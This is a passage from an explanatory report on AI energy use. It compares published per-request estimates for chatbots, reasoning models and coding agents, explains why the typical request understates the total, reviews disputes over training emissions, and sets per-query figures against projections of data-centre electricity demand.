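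Oviedo and colleagues conclude that small-scale tests overstate the energy use of large services by a factor of 4 to 20. This is a good reason not to apply a single-request measurement to ChatGPT. But a company that runs its own model for a few users may use as much energy per request as the small-scale tests measured.

Measurements also go out of date. MIT Technology Review took results from an earlier version of the ML.ENERGY benchmark and doubled the GPU energy to cover the rest of the system. Willison quotes its article's figures as 114 J per response for Llama 3.1 8B and 6,706 J for Llama 3.1 405B. Halving the larger figure gives 0.93 Wh for the GPUs alone. Version 3.0 of the benchmark gives 0.21 Wh for the same model, less than a quarter as much.

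### Two ways to compare models

Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and recorded the system boundary of each. To make them comparable, Bahi multiplied accelerator-only figures by 1.72, the ratio from Google's measurements, and figures that omit only cooling and power distribution by 1.13. After these adjustments, five estimates for the default models of large chatbots (the four in the first table and another for GPT-4o) lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

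Agreement within a factor of 1.8 is encouraging, but the five figures are not fully independent checks. Only Google's is a documented measurement. Epoch AI and Oviedo et al. both assume that H100s run at about 70% of maximum power, so an error there would affect both. The database's reference value for a short answer, 0.34 Wh, is the same as Altman's unexplained figure.

Differences between tasks are much larger:

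| Task | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |

Reasoning models generate many more tokens because they write out intermediate steps before answering. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reference value for these models come from a single study.

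CLEER, the method behind the dashboard, estimates the energy use of closed models, whose weights only their developers hold. The Sustainable AI Group measured more than 20 open models in over 2,400 test runs. CLEER matches each closed model to the open models with the most similar observed performance and uses their measured power to estimate the closed model's energy per token. Outsiders can't measure Google's TPUs this way, so the Gemini estimates start from Google's published accelerator energy. Because the group calibrates CLEER against company disclosures, agreement with those disclosures can't validate the method.

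In CLEER's results, the choice of model changes the energy a task uses more than 30-fold, and newer models don't use less energy than older ones. This is consistent with Google's 33-fold fall because CLEER compares models from many companies on the same number of tokens, while Google tracked the energy used by the typical prompt in one product as the models behind it changed.

### Why the typical request understates the total

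Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, use an approach closer to the counting method. They predict a server's speed from the FLOPs and memory traffic per token with a roofline model, as *Pagoda* does, and multiply the resulting time by the server's power. They assume that arithmetic reaches 40% of its peak rate, and they use a memory efficiency of 43%, which they fitted to six published speed tests. The predicted speed was within a factor of two of the measured speed in 12 of 13 further tests, but the energy estimates have not been checked against metered energy use.

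Garland and Heneghan's simulated requests have a median of 0.30 Wh and a mean of 0.80 Wh, 2.7 times as much. A few long answers cause the difference. If nine short answers take 0.3 Wh each and one long answer takes 5 Wh, the median is 0.3 Wh but the mean is 0.77 Wh, and the long answer uses 65% of the energy. In the simulation, the most energy-intensive tenth of requests used 58% of the energy. The exact ratio of mean to median depends on the mix of tasks, which they chose for illustration.

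The same effect appears in the Microsoft results. At the median of 0.31 Wh, a billion queries would use 0.31 GWh, or 0.41 GWh after a 31% allowance for uneven demand, spare machines and networks. But Oviedo and colleagues simulate a total of 0.73 GWh, which implies a mean of 0.56 Wh per query before the allowance. If a tenth of the queries were long, with a median answer of 5,000 tokens, the total would rise to 1.7 GWh, which implies that the long queries would use about 60% of the energy.

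One user prompt can also start several model calls. For a university with 20,000 students, Garland and Heneghan estimate 17.2 million prompts and 17.3 MWh of energy use in 2026. Multiplying the number of prompts by the energy of the median request gives 5.1 MWh, which is below their estimate by a factor of 3.4. In their high-use scenario for 2030, agents raise the number of model calls to more than twice the number of prompts, and the same calculation gives a result below their estimate by a factor of 15.

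### Agents

An agent makes many model calls per task and rereads a growing record of its earlier steps. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather logged 1,138 prompts to the coding agent Claude Code over eight weeks in 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use*. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* gives his results as about 0.6 kWh for the median session and 3.0 kWh for an average day, with a range of 1.2 to 5.9 kWh. Eight weeks at 3.0 kWh a day come to about 150 Wh per prompt. TokWatt gives the same value for one agent task, based on the same logs.

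Hausfather counted tokens and multiplied them by published energy factors, so these are not meter readings. The range reflects uncertainty about the energy needed to reread earlier context from the key-value cache, which no provider discloses. Estimates for this step differ widely:

| Basis | Wh per million cached tokens |
|---|---|
| Memory count for Llama 3 70B | 3 |
| Factor by Simon Couch, listed in TokWatt | 39 |
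| *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, one engineer's coding assistant | 235 |

The memory count covers only the cache reads from HBM and assumes a 389-token answer, the typical length for that engineer's assistant. Even so, a 70-fold spread in what may be the largest part of an agent's energy use makes the total very uncertain.

We can be much more confident that agents use far more energy than chatbots. By the CLEER method, a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a chat session with the same model, and a heavy agent session uses more than 100 times as much. TokWatt's ratio of 440 is higher partly because it compares an agent task with a single short answer.

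### What has overtaken the trends of 2021

Desislavov and colleagues traced inference energy from 2012 to 2021, using the efficiency of GPUs from the year each network was released. The FLOPs of the most accurate image networks rose from 1.42 billion to 1,040 billion, and better chips offset only part of that growth. But EfficientNet-B1, released in 2019, reached 79% accuracy with no more FLOPs than AlexNet, which reached 57%. They concluded that networks in general use could keep improving at almost constant energy, as long as people didn't use them much more often.

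For scale, they imagined every person running one inference per second. Even the best image networks of the time would have used less energy per person than the human body, which uses about 100 J per second.

Chatbots have made that comparison out of date. One answer takes 0.24 to 0.34 Wh, about as much energy as the human body uses in ten seconds, and a 150 Wh agent task takes about as much as the body uses in an hour and a half. The language models in the 2021 study read a text of about 128 tokens in a single pass, while a chatbot needs a new pass for every token it writes.

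ChatGPT's use has also grown, from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). Ostrovsky also reports that a given level of ability still takes less energy each year, but that larger models and higher demand outweigh the savings. The warning about growing use has therefore held up better than the prospect of energy use staying constant.

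### The dispute over training estimates

Outside estimates of training emissions have sometimes been much further off. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that a neural architecture search run by Google, in which a computer tests many candidate networks to find a good design, had emitted 284 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) put the search's electricity use at 7.5 MWh. At the paper's average of 0.429 tonnes per megawatt-hour for data centres, this is 3.2 tonnes, which makes the earlier estimate nearly 90 times as large.

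Some readers then mistook the search's footprint for that of training a single model, although one search can serve hundreds of training runs. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, state that faulty estimates and extrapolations were 100 to 100,000 times too high.

Outsiders had some excuse, because they had to assume details that Google knew about its own search. According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), an earlier Google paper, the choice of network, processor and data centre can change emissions by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which makes retroactive estimates difficult.

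The Google researchers' forecast has held up less well than their correction. They predicted that training emissions would shrink during the 2020s if the field adopted efficient networks, chips and data centres. As evidence, they showed that the emissions from training a language network to the same quality had fallen 747-fold in four years.

*Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of 95 models, challenges the forecast but not the correction. Emissions per trained model there rose about 100-fold after 2012, although emissions from translation models peaked in 2019. This rise and the correction can both be right, because developers used the efficiency gains to train much larger models. The largest models have kept growing since then. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train one has roughly doubled every year, and that the final training run of xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town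 of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

### Training, manufacturing and use

Inference accounted for about three-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021, and training for the rest, according to Patterson and colleagues. For a single model, the split depends on how long and how widely people use it. Epoch AI estimates that training a model like GPT-4o took 20 to 25 MW for about three months. A billion messages a day at 0.3 Wh each would draw an average of 12.5 MW, so inference would use as much energy as training in five to six months.

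According to Ostrovsky, AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. Ostrovsky estimates that a message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used in development.

Manufacturing's share of emissions depends partly on how clean the electricity is. Google attributes 0.010 g per prompt to making the hardware, which is 30% of the total under market-based accounting but 11% under location-based accounting. For BLOOM, a language model trained on low-carbon French electricity, Epoch AI quotes 11.2 tonnes for making the hardware and 24.7 tonnes for training.

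The figures also differ in what they include. Google counts the manufacture of accelerators, processors and memory, while the Sustainable AI Group also includes data-centre construction. TokWatt's energy estimates exclude manufacturing.

### From one request to all data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). In November 2026 it projected that this would reach 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. The research firm Gartner, whose figures Bahi quotes, expects data centres to use 565 TWh in 2026, including 175 TWh (31%) for servers designed for AI.

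Per-request figures fall far short of these totals. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025, according to Oviedo and colleagues. The table shows several of the figures above multiplied by that number.

| Energy per query | TWh per year |
|---|---|
| 0.05 Wh, counted for a 70-billion-weight model in a batch of 64 | 0.05 |
| 0.24 Wh, Google's median | 0.22 |
| 0.34 Wh, Altman's average | 0.31 |
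| 0.80 Wh, simulated mean | 0.73 |

Even the estimate in the last row is less than half a per cent of the electricity used by AI servers. Using the mean instead of the median changes the estimate, but not by enough to close the gap. Most of the gap comes from work that a count of ChatGPT queries leaves out, such as training, experiments, image and video generation, agents and other companies' services. More than two-thirds of data-centre electricity goes to equipment other than AI servers. Analysts therefore estimate the totals from server shipments and facility data.

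Widespread use of agents could change the comparison. If a billion people each requested 20 short answers a day, the answers would use 2.5 TWh a year by TokWatt's values. Adding ten agent tasks per person per day would raise the total to 550 TWh, nearly as much as Gartner expects all data centres to use in 2026. Bahi presents this as an illustration of scale, not a forecast, and almost all of the total depends on the 150 Wh per task from Hausfather's logs.
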